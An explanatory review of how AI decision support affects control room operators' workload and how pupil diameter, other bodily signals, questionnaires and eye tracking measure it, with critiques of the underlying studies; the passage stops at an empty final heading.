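# AI decision support and operator workload in control rooms: what pupil diameter and other bodily measures show

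## What operators do, what mental workload is and how it is measured

A control room operator monitors and steers a technical system from screens, such as a chemical plant, a power station, an electricity grid or a sector of airspace, and responds to its alarms. For most of a shift, automatic controls steer the system while the operator watches. When something breaks, the operator has to work out what happened and fix it, often within minutes.

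A decision support system (DSS) is software that diagnoses such a situation and recommends an action, leaving the decision to the operator. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* that process plants still hardly use such software. Researchers have, however, built prototypes and tested them with people in simulators, hoping to reduce operators' mental work. The software may instead replace one kind of mental work, such as diagnosing, with another, such as checking. Nobody can observe mental work directly, so researchers infer it from what operators get done, what they report and how their bodies react.

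### From alarm to action

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes several layers of automatic control in chemical plants. At the bottom, feedback loops hold the process at its operating point, and software above them coordinates the loops to increase profit. Both layers are designed on the assumption that the plant stays within the conditions its engineers planned for. Outside those conditions, the automation can usually only sound an alarm or trip the plant, which means shutting it down to a safe state. Trips are undesirable because they interrupt production and because accidents cluster in shutdowns and restarts. The operator has to handle whatever happens between the alarm and the trip.

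In the simulated formaldehyde plant that Amazu and colleagues use, a pump draws methanol out of a tank while nitrogen flows in to keep up the pressure. If the automatic control of the nitrogen fails, the pressure falls and a low-pressure alarm goes off. The operator has to detect the problem by noticing the alarm and judging that it matters more than the others on the list. To diagnose it, the operator opens the diagram of the tank section and looks for a reading that explains the falling pressure. The operator then looks for the right procedure, switches the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual, sets the flow by hand, and checks that the pressure is recovering.

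In the benchmark plant of *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with language models, acknowledging an alarm does not change the process. An uncorrected fault can trigger an alarm, then an interlock (an automatic protective action), and finally a plant stop.

Psychologists divide the sequence more finely. The chapter *Alarm initiated activities* covers eight stages of decision making that go back to the engineer Jens Rasmussen, including activation, observation, identification, interpretation and choosing a goal. In Rasmussen's scheme, an operator who has seen the same pattern many times can go straight from the alarm to the right procedure, while a newcomer has to reason through the stages in between.

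An operator can manage all of this when alarms arrive one at a time. But pipes and heat exchangers connect the parts of a plant, so one fault disturbs many readings, and each reading may have its own alarm. EEMUA, an engineering users' association that publishes a widely used alarm guide, defines an alarm flood as a period in which alarms arrive faster than a single operator can physically address them. The safety consultancy exida sets the threshold at ten or more alarms in ten minutes, and warns that operators in a flood lose their grasp of the situation and are likely to miss alarms. That threshold is five times the twelve alarms an hour that ISA, the International Society of Automation, treats as about the most an operator can manage over a shift. Emerson, which makes control systems, publishes a target of less than 1% of the time in flood.

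Plants have missed such targets badly. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in July 1994, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response and to come early enough for the operator to carry it out. False alarms and unclear messages also cause harm. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for the control room of a particle accelerator, warns that a badly designed alarm system can create more problems than it solves.

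### Workload, effort and awareness

Mental workload is usually defined as the ratio of the mental resources a task requires to the limited resources the person has available. Diarra, Theurel and Paty (2025) give this definition in *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, but note that the field has not agreed on one. They treat "cognitive workload" as the same thing, as do most people who use the terms. Because workload is relative to the person's available resources, the same alarm creates more workload for a novice than for an expert.

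Mental effort is the mental capacity a person actually uses. It usually rises and falls with workload, but an operator facing an unmanageable flood of alarms may stop trying, and effort then drops while the task remains as demanding as before. A drop in effort can therefore mean that the task became easier or that the operator disengaged, and no bodily measurement can distinguish these cases without some evidence of what the operator was doing at the time.

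Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers call these levels perception, understanding and projection, following the psychologist Mica Endsley. An operator can have a low workload and still have poor situation awareness. For example, if the nitrogen supply to the methanol tank is slowly failing, the automatic controller compensates by opening the valve further and further, so the pressure stays normal and no alarm sounds. The operator sees a steady reading and has almost nothing to do, but does not know that the valve is almost fully open and that the pressure will soon collapse.

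*Operators' Load Monitoring and Management* (Kale, Rohács and Rohács, 2020) describes how automation shifts pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers from active control to passive monitoring, while giving them more information than they can use in an emergency. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift in process plants, where long stretches of monitoring leave operators "out of the loop" and they are then needed within seconds when an alarm sounds. Too little workload can hurt performance because attention drifts.

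### What decision support takes over, and what it adds

In the usual design, as the survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes it, the software puts the data in context and recommends an action, and the operator keeps the authority to evaluate and execute it. For the methanol tank, the software takes over much of the diagnosis and the search for a procedure. Amazu and colleagues built a version that shows a simplified procedure in a suggestion box, and operators can also use the full procedures.

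Decision support also adds work. The operator has to read the recommendation, compare it with the readings and decide whether to trust it. If the two disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong while the pressure keeps falling. A thorough check amounts to making the diagnosis oneself, so the software then saves little beyond the search for the procedure. Skipping the check saves a lot of effort, but an operator who skips it can miss the software's mistakes. So when a study finds lower workload with decision support, we also need to know whether the operators still understood the plant.

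Taking the right action does not always require knowing the cause of the problem. Alhazmi ran a simulated chemical plant through 15 episodes with no human operator. The basic automatic control ended in a trip every time. An AI model that could adjust the plant's settings kept it within its limits and named the correct cause in all 15. A scripted table of rules that reacted to alarm thresholds also kept the plant within its limits, but it identified the cause in only 2. An operator who accepts every recommendation could similarly have a good record and little idea of what went wrong.

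### Performance and self-report

Performance measures come from simulator or plant logs. For the methanol tank, Amazu and colleagues (2025) define reaction time as the time from the start of the fault until the operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual, and recovery time as the time until the low-pressure alarm clears. Accuracy is the squared distance between the operator's setting and the middle of the range given in the procedure. Logging doesn't disturb anyone, but logs are a weak guide to workload because an operator under strain can try harder and finish just as fast as one who found the task easy.

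The most common way to measure workload is to ask people about it. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rate six aspects of a task they have just finished: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is often the plain average of the six. Amazu and colleagues print a formula that takes the square root of that average, which keeps people in the same order but shrinks the differences between high scores, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of other studies. Diarra and colleagues list the standard criticisms of such ratings: people give answers that make them look good, one strong impression affects all their other answers, and they rate the task only afterwards, so their ratings can miss two frantic minutes in an otherwise calm quarter of an hour.

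SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, applies the same approach to awareness. Operators rate their own understanding of the situation (U), the demand it placed on their attention (D) and the supply of attention they could bring to it (S). The score is

SART = U − (D − S)

An operator with U = 15, D = 12 and S = 18 scores 21. If a support tool makes the situation feel simpler and D falls to 8, the score rises to 25, although the operator knows nothing more about the plant. SART therefore partly measures workload, which may be why Kale and colleagues list it among the techniques for measuring operator load. It also depends on people noticing what they have missed, which is hard to do.

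In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers question the operator while the task runs and the screens stay visible. An older technique, SAGAT, freezes the simulation instead. In the formaldehyde simulator, researchers usually asked questions in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, one for each level of awareness. Operators first said which of two alarms they would verify first and why, next why the alarm had gone off and what they intended to do, and finally what they expected to change after their intervention. The supervisors scored each spoken answer from 1 to 5. SPAM comes closer than SART to testing what people know, but asking which of two alarms to verify first also directs the operator to those alarms, and answering takes up some of the capacity that the researchers want to measure.

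### Signals from the body

Bodily measures can be recorded continuously and do not depend on an operator's memory or candour. Most of them reflect activity in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates organs without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down. The response times below are approximate textbook values.

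| Measure | Nerves that drive it | Change under strain | How fast | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Both branches | Rises | A beat or two when parasympathetic braking eases; several seconds or more for the sympathetic part | Movement, posture, speech, heat |
| Heart rate variability (HRV) | Mainly parasympathetic | Falls | Researchers usually compute it over about 5 minutes | Breathing pattern and so speech, movement, age |
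| Electrodermal activity (EDA) | Sympathetic only | Rises | 1 to 3 seconds for a single response, minutes for the general level | Room temperature, humidity, movement, deep breaths, sudden noise |
| Skin temperature | Sympathetic, through the blood vessels | Falls, above all at the nose and fingers | Tens of seconds to minutes | Room temperature, clothing, movement |

Caffeine also complicates these measurements because it tends to raise skin conductance and can narrow blood vessels in the skin. Its effect on the heart varies with the dose and with how much caffeine the person usually consumes.

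At rest, the parasympathetic nerve to the heart keeps heart rate below the pace the heart would set by itself. Strain raises heart rate by reducing this parasympathetic activity, and stronger strain also increases sympathetic activity. Diarra and colleagues cite a finding that heart rate varies by up to 50% in field studies but by no more than 10% in the laboratory. For a resting rate of 70 beats a minute, 10% is 7 beats, and walking across the room can change heart rate by as much.

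Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in time between heartbeats. One common index, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals, and it tends to fall under sustained mental effort. Many researchers also report LF/HF, the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in the heartbeat, which tends to rise, though physiologists dispute what it reflects. Heart measures do not always agree. In a study of office work reviewed by Diarra and colleagues, RMSSD fell and LF/HF rose with workload, but heart rate did not change significantly.

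Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands. These glands have no parasympathetic supply, so EDA is an unusually specific sign of arousal. Arousal is broader than workload, however, and a loud alarm horn can produce a response in an operator who has nothing to work out. Sensor placement also matters, because the sweat glands under a wristband react less to mental events than those of the palm and fingers.

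Skin temperature falls when sympathetic nerves narrow the blood vessels and less warm blood reaches the surface. Much of the evidence linking it to workload comes from infrared cameras pointed at the nose, and even those results differ between individuals. Skin temperature changes slowly, so it is poorly suited to tracking minute-to-minute changes in workload during a plant upset.

All four signals respond to stress as well as to workload, and an operator can be stressed with little to do or handle a demanding task without stress. Some research methods also affect the signals. For example, answering SPAM questions aloud changes an operator's breathing. Resting values differ a good deal between people, so researchers usually compare each person's later readings with a baseline, which is that person's own value in a reference period.

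Pupil diameter is another such measure. The pupil widens slightly during mental effort, usually by less than half a millimetre. Light changes pupil size far more than mental effort does, so glancing from a dark screen to a bright one can hide the effect completely.

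## Why pupils widen with mental effort: the digit-memory experiments

The task-evoked pupil response, the small widening that accompanies mental effort, usually amounts to a tenth of the pupil's diameter or a little more. Researchers accept it as a sign of effort largely because of laboratory experiments from the 1960s, in which experimenters recorded the pupil while making a mental task harder step by step. Those experiments used spoken material and steady lighting. Control room operators read from screens of varying brightness, so changes in their pupil size are much harder to interpret.

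### Mental arithmetic

In 1964 the psychologists Eckhard Hess and James Polt read four multiplication problems aloud to five people and filmed their pupils. They compared the average pupil size in the 2.5 seconds before the question with the average in the 2.5 seconds before the answer. The harder the problem, the more the pupil had widened.

Half a century later de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, repeated the experiment with 182 students, who read the problems on a screen and pressed a key when they had the answer. They calculated the widening in several ways, as a percentage of the pupil's size before the problem appeared:

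| Problem | 1964: before the answer | 2021: before the answer | 2021: largest widening | 2021: 3 seconds after the problem appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 10.8% | 9.1% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| 8 × 13 | 11.3% | 10.5% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| 13 × 14 | 18.3% | 11.1% | 17.3% | 8.2% |
| 16 × 23 | 21.6% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 7.8% |

The students' pupils averaged about 4 mm before the problems, so a widening of 12.5% is about half a millimetre. On Hess and Polt's own measure, the hardest problem still widened pupils more than the easiest, but the gap fell from 10.8 percentage points to 3.4. Three seconds into the problem, the order was reversed, and the easiest problem produced the widest pupils.

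Timing explains much of this. People solve 7 × 8 so fast that the 2.5 seconds before the answer often include time before the pupil starts to widen, which artificially lowers the average for easy problems. The largest widening is artificially high for hard problems, because they take longer and give the pupil more time to reach a high value. Pupil widening did not differ significantly among the four problems at the moment the students pressed the key. So the arithmetic experiments show that solving a problem widens the pupil, but they are weaker evidence that a harder problem widens it more.

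### Holding digits in memory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty avoided the timing problem in 1966 by setting the pace themselves. In their experiment, described in *Pupil Dilation as an Index of Workload* (Beatty, 1980), people listened to three to seven digits read out at one per second, waited two seconds and then repeated them. A seven-digit trial therefore took about 16 seconds, with seven for listening, two for waiting and seven for speaking.

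The pupil widened a little with each digit heard, was widest during the pause, and narrowed back to its starting size as the person spoke the digits. Longer strings produced a higher peak. Beatty later charted the peaks for strings of different lengths, using data from W. Scott Peavler of Bell Telephone Laboratories that closely matched the 1966 results. The peak was roughly 0.2 mm for two digits, 0.4 mm for four and between 0.5 and 0.6 mm for seven, so each extra digit added about 0.07 mm on average.

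The narrowing during recall is the most informative part of the result because it matches the step-by-step fall in the number of digits left to remember. If nervousness about the test caused the widening, there would be no obvious reason for the pupil to narrow with each digit while the person was still performing. Speaking aloud should not shrink the pupil either.

Kahneman and Beatty also varied the difficulty while keeping the number of items at four. Four unrelated words widened the pupil more than four digits did. Pupils widened most when people had to add one to each digit before repeating it, so that 3916 became 4027.

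Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, describes a further check in which people did this add-one task while watching for a K among letters flashed in quick succession. The experimenters paid them for the letters only if they also got the digits right, so the digits took priority. The share of Ks that people missed rose and fell during the trial much as pupil size did, with the pupil slightly behind. This is good evidence that the widening follows the amount of mental capacity in use, because the missed letters measure spare capacity independently of the pupil.

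In another experiment, Kahneman and his colleagues offered ten cents on some trials and two on others, for an easy task and a harder one. The higher stake had a marginal effect on the pupil in the easy task and none in the harder one. Kahneman concluded that people decide whether to do a task, and that the task then largely determines how much effort they spend. He compared this to a toaster, which the user switches on but whose design determines how much current it draws. People can, however, stop at any time.

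Kahneman and Beatty's subjects listened, but control room operators read most of their information. Klingner, Tversky and Hanrahan, in *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*, presented digit recall, multiplication and a vigilance task both aloud and on a screen. They controlled for the known visual influences on the pupil and found similar patterns of widening. The amount of material on the screen may matter less than its difficulty. *Pupil dilation reveals attentional load* found that pupil size differed between an easier and a harder condition with the same number of items, but not between equally hard conditions with different numbers of items. If this holds for operators, twenty alarms that obviously belong together might widen the pupil less than three that contradict one another.

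### From the brain to the iris

The pupil is a hole in the iris, and two muscles control its size. The sphincter, a ring around the hole, narrows the pupil when parasympathetic nerves make it contract. The dilator, whose fibres run outward like the spokes of a wheel, widens the pupil when sympathetic nerves make it contract. The pupil's diameter depends on the balance between the two muscles.

In the pupillary light reflex, bright light acts mainly on the sphincter. Nerve cells in the retina signal to a relay in the upper brainstem, which excites a cluster of cells called the Edinger–Westphal nucleus. From there, parasympathetic nerves make the sphincter contract.

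Mental effort acts on the same muscles by another path. In *A Pupillometric Index of Operator Workload* (1980), Beatty traced this path to the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem and regulates arousal. When the cortex has more to process, activity in this network rises. Experiments with electrical stimulation showed that the network then both excites the sympathetic nerves, so that the dilator pulls harder, and inhibits the parasympathetic nerves, so that the sphincter relaxes. Both effects widen the pupil.

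Neuroscientists have since concentrated on one small part of this region, the locus coeruleus, which supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical that makes other brain cells more responsive. Locus coeruleus activity tends to rise and fall with pupil size, but other brain regions also act on the pupil, so a pupil recording is an indirect measure of that activity.

Cells in the locus coeruleus have a steady background firing rate, called tonic firing, which drifts over minutes and hours with alertness, and the pupil's resting size drifts with it. The cells also fire in short bursts, called phasic firing, after events that matter for the task. The task-evoked pupil response goes with these bursts and begins within a fraction of a second. Kahneman reports that pupils widened by about 10% in the first second after people heard a familiar name and had to produce that person's telephone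 number. Very high tonic firing tends to go with weak bursts, so a tense, distractible person can have wide pupils that hardly respond to the task.

Brief changes in pupil size and changes in resting size require different comparisons. Kahneman and Beatty measured brief changes by comparing each peak with the seconds before it. An average over a fifteen-minute simulator scenario mostly reflects resting size and dilutes the brief changes. If an operator's pupil widens by 0.3 mm for ten seconds in every minute, the average rises by only 0.05 mm.

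### Light

*Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* puts the widening from effort at no more than 0.5 mm and the range due to light at about 6 mm. A textbook approximation, the Moon–Spencer formula, gives a sense of what this means for a screen:

D = 4.9 − 3 × tanh(0.4 × log₁₀ L)

D is the pupil's diameter in millimetres, and L is the luminance of what the person sees, in candelas per square metre, the unit manufacturers use for monitor brightness. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the formula gives diameters between 1.9 and 7.9 mm.

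Suppose an operator is looking at a dark process display that averages 10 candelas per square metre, for which the formula gives a pupil diameter of 3.76 mm. An alarm sounds, and the operator thinks hard enough to widen the pupil by 0.3 mm, about as much as holding three digits in memory. But the operator also opens a procedure with a white background to deal with the alarm, which doubles the average luminance to 20. The formula now gives 3.47 mm, and the effort widens the pupil to 3.77 mm. The eye tracker therefore records an increase of only 0.01 mm, because the brighter screen has offset almost all of the widening caused by effort.

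When the operator closes the white page and relaxes, the drop in light alone widens the pupil by 0.29 mm, which looks like mental effort.

Even a small increase in brightness can shrink the pupil enough that someone comparing two interfaces could easily mistake the change for reduced workload. If a new interface raised average brightness from 10 to 12, the formula predicts that the pupil would be 0.08 mm smaller, which is about the effect of holding one digit fewer in memory. The formula describes an average eye adapted to steady light, so these figures are rough, but real people's pupils show the same problem.

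Equalising the average brightness of two displays does not remove the effect of brightness on pupil size, because the pupil responds most to the spot a person is looking at. De Winter and colleagues showed people ten photographs adjusted to the same average brightness. When the photographs appeared, pupils narrowed by about 5% for some and 10% for others. The darkness of the spot where people first looked correlated at 0.89 with the pupil change one second later. The difference between photographs was about 0.2 mm, as much as the response to holding two digits in memory.

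Beatty faced this objection in 1978, when he presented his work to a meeting of airline pilots. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center asked how anyone could compare cockpit displays this way when the lighting changed from moment to moment. Beatty called the problem severe and recommended measuring the separate parts of a pilot's work in the laboratory, with equally bright displays, before trying a cockpit with sunlight coming through one window.

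### Gaze, blinks, age, fatigue and arousal

When the eye turns away from an eye tracker's camera, the camera sees the round pupil as an ellipse. A turn of 20 degrees makes a 4 mm pupil look about 3.76 mm wide on its narrow side, an error of 0.24 mm. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Marc Pomplun and Sindhura Sunkara reported in 2003 that measured pupil size depended systematically on the direction of gaze, while Klingner and two colleagues argued in 2008 that fitting an ellipse to the image avoids the distortion, since the long side of the ellipse stays the same. In a control room with several monitors, the error could favour one condition, because operators who use a support tool on a side screen will look to the side more often.

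Blinks cause false changes in measured pupil size because the eyelid covers part of the pupil before the eye shuts, so the tracker briefly records a very small pupil. De Winter and colleagues smoothed the signal over a tenth of a second and replaced the data during each blink with a straight line. Researchers often also remove the data just before and after each blink, when the lid is still moving.

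Age reduces the pupil's resting size and how far it can widen or narrow. *Pupillometry as a measure of cognitive effort in younger and older adults* (2010) reports that memory load still affected older people's pupils, and that the effect was larger than in younger people once the researchers adjusted for the lower reactivity of older eyes. Sentence complexity affected only the younger group's pupils. The pupil responses of an experienced crew and a group of students can therefore differ because of age, even when their workload is the same.

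As people tire, their resting pupils shrink and begin to waver slowly. The pupil's brief responses to mental effort may continue for some time. Beatty told the pilots that the pupil indicated load as accurately after an hour of memory tests as at the start. Fatigue is more likely to distort an average over a long session. If every operator tries the support tool in the last scenario of the day, their pupils will probably be smaller then whether or not the tool helps, so experimenters vary the order.

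Emotion also widens the pupil. In the Delft experiments, pupils widened by about 5% when people saw line drawings of nudes, but by less than 1% when they saw drawings of babies or landscapes. The nudes were drawn so that brightness could not explain the result. Emotionally charged words produced larger pupils than neutral ones. Kahneman thought the fundamental difficulty in measuring effort this way was that the body reacts similarly to effort and to stress. He still considered the pupil the best single bodily index of effort, ahead of skin conductance, and thought an increase in heart rate could not be used as an index at all.

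### Subtracting and dividing

Researchers can correct a pupil measurement for the person's baseline in two ways. They can subtract the baseline, which gives a change in millimetres:

response = pupil during the task − baseline

Or they can divide by it, which gives a percentage:

response = 100 × (pupil during the task − baseline) / baseline

Hess used percentages, and de Winter and colleagues did the same so that the results would be comparable. Subtraction is more common in recent work, according to O'Bryan, Kemball-Cook and Song (2024) in *Deconstructing the task-evoked pupillary response*.

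The two methods can give different results for the same data. If two operators' pupils both widen by 0.3 mm, one from a baseline of 3 mm and the other from 5 mm, subtraction gives 0.3 mm for both. Dividing the change by the baseline gives 10% for the first operator and 6% for the second, as if the first had worked much harder.

The right answer depends on whether the response grows in proportion to the pupil's baseline size. Beatty cites experiments by John Bradshaw around 1970 in which the size of the response stayed the same over a wide range of baselines, which favours subtraction. But a pupil already near its maximum cannot widen much further, and O'Bryan and colleagues point out that baseline size also affects the shape of the response.

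Dividing by the baseline distorts results more than subtracting it when the recorded baseline is too small. Suppose that an operator's pupil widens from 4.0 to 4.3 mm on each of twenty trials, a response of 0.3 mm or 7.5%. On one trial, a half-closed eyelid makes the tracker record a baseline of 1.5 mm instead of 4.0 mm. The response on that trial is then 2.8 mm by subtraction and 187% by division. The average over all twenty trials becomes 0.43 mm by subtraction, about 40% too high, and 16.5% by division, more than double the true value. One bad baseline in twenty could therefore create a false difference between two conditions or hide a real one.

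For these reasons, published guidelines on pupil measurement generally recommend subtracting the baseline. They advise measuring it over a short period immediately before the event, plotting the baselines to find impossible values, and excluding the affected trials before looking at the results. Researchers should also plot the uncorrected data, report how much of the recording they lost to blinks, keep brightness the same across conditions, and give the pupil time to recover between trials.

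Such rules suit experiments with many short trials. A plant upset may last ten minutes, and both what the operator sees and what the operator has to think about may differ before and after it. A baseline recorded in front of a dark screen cannot correct for the brightness of a white page that the operator opens five minutes later.

### Indices based on fast fluctuations

Some researchers have tried to remove the effect of light from the recording afterwards instead of controlling the light itself. In 2000 the psychologist Sandra Marshall proposed an "index of cognitive activity", which she patented. It is based on the idea that the pupil responds to light fairly slowly and regularly, while mental effort adds short, abrupt widenings. A wavelet transform separates the two by splitting the signal into slow and fast components and keeping track of when each occurs. The analyst discards the slow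 components, removes fluctuations small enough to be noise, and counts the remaining sharp widenings per second. Other researchers have since published open variants, including one that uses the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations.

One weakness of the method is that the iris muscles are slow, so the fast part of the signal is tiny and can be confused with the abrupt changes caused by a blink or jitter in the tracker. Whether the measure rises or falls with effort also depends on which fluctuations the analyst keeps. Kahneman and Beatty observed that the rhythmic widening and narrowing of a resting pupil almost disappeared when people did mental arithmetic, so a measure that included those slower waves would fall with effort.

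Researchers have to vary brightness and task difficulty independently, and find that such an index follows only difficulty, to show that it resists light. Many tests of new pupil measures lack this step. Fuhl, Zabel and colleagues (2023) omitted it in *A temporally quantized distribution of pupil diameters as a new feature*, which tests a measure that uses the spread of pupil sizes within successive segments of a recording instead of their average. They applied the measure to 188 recordings from 47 people who searched pictures for an object, with or without time pressure and with or without counting backwards aloud. They then used a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to predict whether each person's NASA-TLX score was low, medium or high.

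The new measure classified 68% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 61% for the best classifier that used established eye-tracking statistics. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 38 recordings, so the difference was about three recordings. Everyone worked under controlled lighting, so the experiment did not test how the measure performs when the light changes. Fuhl and colleagues write that studies of cognitive load and pupil size have to use strict lighting conditions. An index meant for control rooms needs to work in changing light before anyone relies on it there.

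### Relief or disengagement

Even a researcher who had solved all these problems, and knew that an operator's pupils were smaller with a support tool because the operator was using less mental effort, would not know from pupil size alone whether the tool had made the task easier or the operator had stopped trying.

Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) gave 22 students strings of 5, 9 and 13 digits to remember. Most people can hold about seven digits in memory. The students' pupils widened with each digit up to that limit and then stopped widening, and beyond nine digits they began to narrow, although the task was then at its hardest. Peavler found a similar levelling off and interpreted it as a "momentary suspension of processing effort". His experiment also tested whether anxiety causes part of the widening, in which case hopelessly long strings should widen the pupil further.

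Pupil size also varies with difficulty in mental arithmetic. Hope (1971), in *Pupillary size change as correlated with mental activity*, found that harder multiplications went with larger pupils when people answered correctly and smaller pupils when they answered wrongly. Judging difficulty by pupil size alone would therefore make the hard problems seem easy for people who got them wrong.

Differences between people also make pupil responses harder to interpret. Beatty's doctoral student Sylvia Ahern found that students with higher intelligence scores had smaller pupil responses to the same multiplication problems, presumably because they needed less effort. But Neuroscience News' *Pupil Dilation Linked to Working Memory Capacity* reports a study of 179 students in which those whose pupils widened more tended to do better on memory tasks. So a small response can mean that someone finds the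 task easy or is putting little effort into it.

*Using Pupil Diameter to Measure Cognitive Load* (Minadakis and Lohan, 2018) describes an experiment that comes closer to decision support. Thirty-one people played a card-matching game in which a robot gave clues when they asked. Those who asked more often had fewer moments of wide pupils, with a correlation of −0.33. The evidence is weak, because the reported p-value is 0.041 but an ordinary two-sided test of that correlation in 31 people gives about 0.07. The definition of a wide pupil is also loose. The software counted anything above 70% of the largest diameter as high load, so a resting pupil of 4 mm would qualify if the largest was 5 mm.

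Even a solid correlation would not show the cause. The clues may have spared people the work of remembering where the cards lay, or the people who asked for many clues may have been less interested in the game. Some may have asked for the robot's help just because it earned extra points.

In most laboratory tasks, researchers can tell from performance whether people are still trying, since those who stop get worse results. This check is weaker with decision support. At the methanol tank, an operator who has understood the nitrogen failure with the software's help and one who has only followed its suggestion may both open the correct valve, and both may have small pupils. A researcher can tell them apart by asking during the task why the pressure is falling, or by having the software recommend the wrong valve and recording who notices.

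## Eye tracking of operators during simulated plant upsets

Chemical engineers began recording operators' pupils around 2015, hoping to detect when an operator was struggling before the plant got out of control. None of them gave the operators software that recommends actions, but their experiments still matter for decision support, because comparing pupil size with and without such software only makes sense if pupil size follows workload during an upset.

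### Students running an ethanol plant

Much of this work comes from a group around Babji Srinivasan and Rajagopalan Srinivasan, two chemical engineers at the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their participants, mostly students who know some control theory, run a simulated plant in which ethene and water react to form ethanol. The reaction gives off heat, and coolant flowing around the reactor keeps the temperature in range. The screen shows eleven measured variables, a list of active alarms and a trend graph of one variable the participant chooses. When something disturbs the process, the participant must work out what is wrong and open or close valves until the alarms clear.

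Bhavsar, Parmar and colleagues described early pupil results from this plant in *Attention Aware Systems in Process Control Rooms through Real-Time Pupillometry*. Most participants' pupils widened after an alarm and narrowed once the last alarm had cleared. The researchers interpreted this as workload rising and falling. That is plausible, but an alarm can also widen pupils by startling people, and people may relax at the end of a task whether or not it was hard. Comparing these alarms with alarms that require no thought would help separate the effects.

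The group then tested 44 participants. Bhavsar, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2016), in *Pupillometry Based Real-Time Monitoring of Operator's Cognitive Workload to Prevent Human Error*, concluded that changes in pupil size during an upset contain "distinct signatures" of whether the participant can manage it. According to Srinivasan, Bhavsar and Srinivasan (2016), in *A Multivariate Data Driven Approach for Modelling the Cognitive Behaviour*, participants under high workload look at many variables because they don't yet know the cause of the upset, while confident participants look at few and their pupils hardly widen.

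Wide pupils should be a sign of trouble in this plant, but a monitor meant to prevent errors has to detect them before things go wrong. A participant who opens the wrong valve and sees the temperature climb now has a harder problem, so the pupils may widen because the recovery is already failing. Small pupils and a fixed gaze are also ambiguous, since they could come from someone who is sure of the wrong diagnosis.

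### Where operators look

Eye tracking can reveal a poor understanding of an upset that a record of successes and failures would miss. In Bhavsar, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2015), *Performance Monitoring of Control Room Operators through Eye Gaze Analysis*, students worked on ten tasks each, and 91% of the tasks ended with the plant under control. Yet nearly 12% of the successful operators had gaze patterns that closely resembled those of operators who had failed. They paid less attention to the variables that the disturbance directly affected and spent less time on the trend graph of the main one. The researchers took this as a sign that these operators did not understand the process well.

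In *Eye gaze movement studies of control room operators*, Sharma, Bhavsar and colleagues similarly concluded from a study of 72 participants that patterns of fixations (pauses in which the eye rests on one spot) reflect what operators have learned and how aware they are.

To turn gaze patterns into a number, the group uses entropy, a measure of how scattered someone's attention is. In its simplest form the formula is

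H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of viewing time that goes to area i of the screen. An operator who divides attention equally among the eleven variables has an entropy of about 3.5 bits. One who spends 90% of the time on one variable and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.8 bits. According to *Quantifying situation awareness of control room operators using eye-gaze behavior* (2017), measures of this kind reliably identified participants' situation awareness in the different phases of an upset, and the group reports that experts had lower entropy than novices. Entropy does not depend on which variable the operator is watching, however. Staring at the wrong variable gives the same 0.8 bits as staring at the right one, so it needs to be combined with a measure of whether the operator is looking at what matters.

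In *Toward Preventing Accidents in Process Industries by Inferring the Cognitive State* (2018), Das, Iqbal and Bhavsar separated operators' consistent actions from inconsistent ones and used them to locate the main changes in an operator's state of mind during a task. They then looked for eye-tracking measures that followed those changes and found two: the duration of fixations and the duration of saccades, the quick jumps between fixations.

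Fixation duration has a practical advantage over pupil size because screen brightness affects it far less. But a long fixation can come from either someone struggling to interpret a reading or an expert who knows where to look. Experienced nuclear operators, for example, spend more time fixating than novices do during emergencies.

### Working refinery operators

Students may not react as working operators do. For *Using eye tracking for live measures of workload*, Noah and Rothrock (2015) recruited 48 control room operators from a major oil refinery, who had an average of 7.5 years of experience. The operators watched an overview of a simulated crude oil process on two monitors and clicked on any gauge that changed, while managing an unrelated task on a third monitor. Each operator did one nine-minute scenario with about 28 abnormal events and another with about 47, and half did the harder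 scenario first.

Average pupil size was larger in the harder scenario, while NASA-TLX ratings did not distinguish the two scenarios. Noah and Rothrock concluded that pupil measurement is more sensitive than questionnaires.

Their statistics do not support this conclusion, because they averaged pupil diameter across all operators at each second and then tested whether the two resulting curves differed. The result was F(1,448) = 706, where F compares the difference between conditions with the leftover scatter and 448 reflects the number of observations the test treats as independent. But 48 operators with two scenarios each provide only 96 scenario averages. The test counted successive seconds as separate evidence, although a pupil has nearly the same size from one second to the next. The large F therefore shows that the two average curves differ, but not that the difference would recur in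 another group of operators. F could still be large if 30 of the 48 operators had slightly larger pupils in the harder scenario and 18 had slightly smaller ones.

The NASA-TLX test used one rating per operator and scenario, so its corresponding number was 42. This test was much stricter, which made the comparison between the two measures unfair.

Pupils were also larger in the first scenario than in the second, regardless of which was harder, and the F for this difference was even larger, at 980. NASA-TLX ratings were higher in the first scenario too. The operators did not perform better in the second, so practice alone probably doesn't explain these differences. They may have been nervous at first or tired later.

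### Why wide pupils can go with good or bad performance

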